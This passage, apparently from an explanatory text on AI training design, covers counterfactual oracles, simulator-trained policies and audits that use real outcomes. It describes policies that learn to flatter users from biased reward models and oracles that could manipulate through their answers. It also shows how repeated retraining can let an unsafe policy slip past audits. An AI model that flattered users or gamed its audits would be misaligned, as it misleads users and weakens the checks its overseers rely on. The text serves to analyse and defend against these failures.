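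2. A random event decides, with a small probability, that the answer will remain unread.
3. If it remains unread, a machine later compares it with what actually happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise people read the answer and use it, and the oracle receives a fixed reward that does not depend on what happens.

The answer can therefore affect the reward only when it cannot affect anyone's behaviour. The other design restricts the oracle to a short list of possible answers, which leaves little room for a manipulative message.

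The counterfactual oracle learns from real outcomes, except those that its own answers could have influenced. For the lender with q = 0.05 + 0.5p, suppose that when the answer goes unread, the lender charges ordinary interest and 5% of borrowers default. The oracle will learn to predict 5%, and its training doesn't reward self-fulfilling predictions. But the prediction is accurate only if nobody acts on it. When the lender uses it to set interest rates, 7.5% of borrowers default.

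A controller cannot use this design, because its task is to influence outcomes. If a robot computes a step but does not take it, nobody learns whether the step would have ended in a fall. Excluding every outcome that a controller influences would exclude all outcome feedback and leave the simulator's errors uncorrected. In the robot tests of SCORE described in "Limiting the damage without real outcomes", unconstrained training in a simulator halved the policies' success on the real robot. Those policies failed because they had learned movements that work only in the simulator, and they had no incentive to influence anyone.

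Training in an open loop can still create incentives to manipulate. If a simulator contains simulated people who reward flattery, training in it will produce a policy that flatters. So will training on a reward model built from ratings that favoured flattery, even if people gave those ratings only once, long before deployment. The policy then keeps flattering real users after deployment, although their reactions never reach the training process.

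The argument for withholding real outcomes is therefore stronger for some systems than for others. A walking controller has few ways to influence its measurements, and simulators often misrepresent slipping and falling, so withholding outcomes removes important corrections and adds little protection. The protection is more valuable for a system that talks to millions of people, because it has many ways to influence them. But simulations of people are among the least reliable, as the comparisons with real customers in the previous section showed, so the systems with the strongest case for withholding outcomes are also the hardest to train well without them.

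It is also difficult to withhold outcomes completely. Engineers read complaints, notice which version customers prefer, and adjust the simulator or the reward in response. Each adjustment brings some feedback from real outcomes into training, and usually nobody records how much.

### Outcomes for audits only

As a compromise, designers can use real outcomes to decide whether a policy stays in use, but never to train it. If a policy does badly, an older version replaces it. Training doesn't include the reward for each real action, so the controller has much less opportunity to learn how to influence the result.

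*Physical AI* describes a procedure for testing a new policy in a fleet of vial-handling robots, as part of a process that otherwise allows learning from operation. The team sets the acceptance criteria before the trial. A few robots then run the new policy under supervision while others keep the old one for comparison. The team reports results separately for each hardware version, because a better average can hide a decline on one type of gripper. If more caps start to slip, the team stops the rollout and returns the affected robots to the last configuration that passed. Those robots must pass a physical test before they return to work. *Physical AI* notes that restoring the old software does not recover a spilled sample. It also says that the trials used to decide acceptance must be kept separate from those used in development.

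An audit leaks information each time its result influences what the developers do next. Suppose an audit wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5% of the time by luck. A team whose policy fails may retrain it with a different random starting point and try again. If all its policies are in fact unsafe and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n attempts:

| Attempts | Chance that an unsafe policy passes |
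|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |

The team has never trained on a real outcome, but it has searched for a policy that passes the audit. If the auditors report scores instead of only pass or fail, the audit leaks more information to the team. A team that keeps the highest-scoring policy will also overestimate how well it performs, because of the optimizer's curse.

Auditors can allow for this by limiting the number of attempts in advance and making each audit stricter. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 attempts, each audit can have at most a 0.25% chance of passing an unsafe policy. A robot that must fail less than once in 1,000 trials would then have to complete about 6,000 trials in a row without a failure, instead of 3,000. Every audit also needs new trials, because a team that has seen the old ones can adapt to them.

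Stricter audits do not help against faults that the audit cannot detect. Suppose 20% of a team's candidate policies are sound, 40% have a fault that the audit always finds, and 40% have one that it never finds. Choosing at random among the policies that pass raises the chance of getting a sound one from 20% to 33%. The audit is worth having, but it cannot detect any of the faults that remain, so repeating it will not remove them. Auditors have to look for new kinds of harm as well as repeat the old measurements. OpenAI's expert testers did this informally when they noticed that something was wrong.

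Audits also cannot improve a policy. If the owners of the speed machine from the earlier sections audit it at a speed of 12.5, they will find a loss of 31.25 and halt it. They will then return to the old speed of 2, which earns 16, although the best speed, 5, would earn 25. The simulator will keep recommending 12.5 until somebody uses the failed run to correct its wear coefficient.
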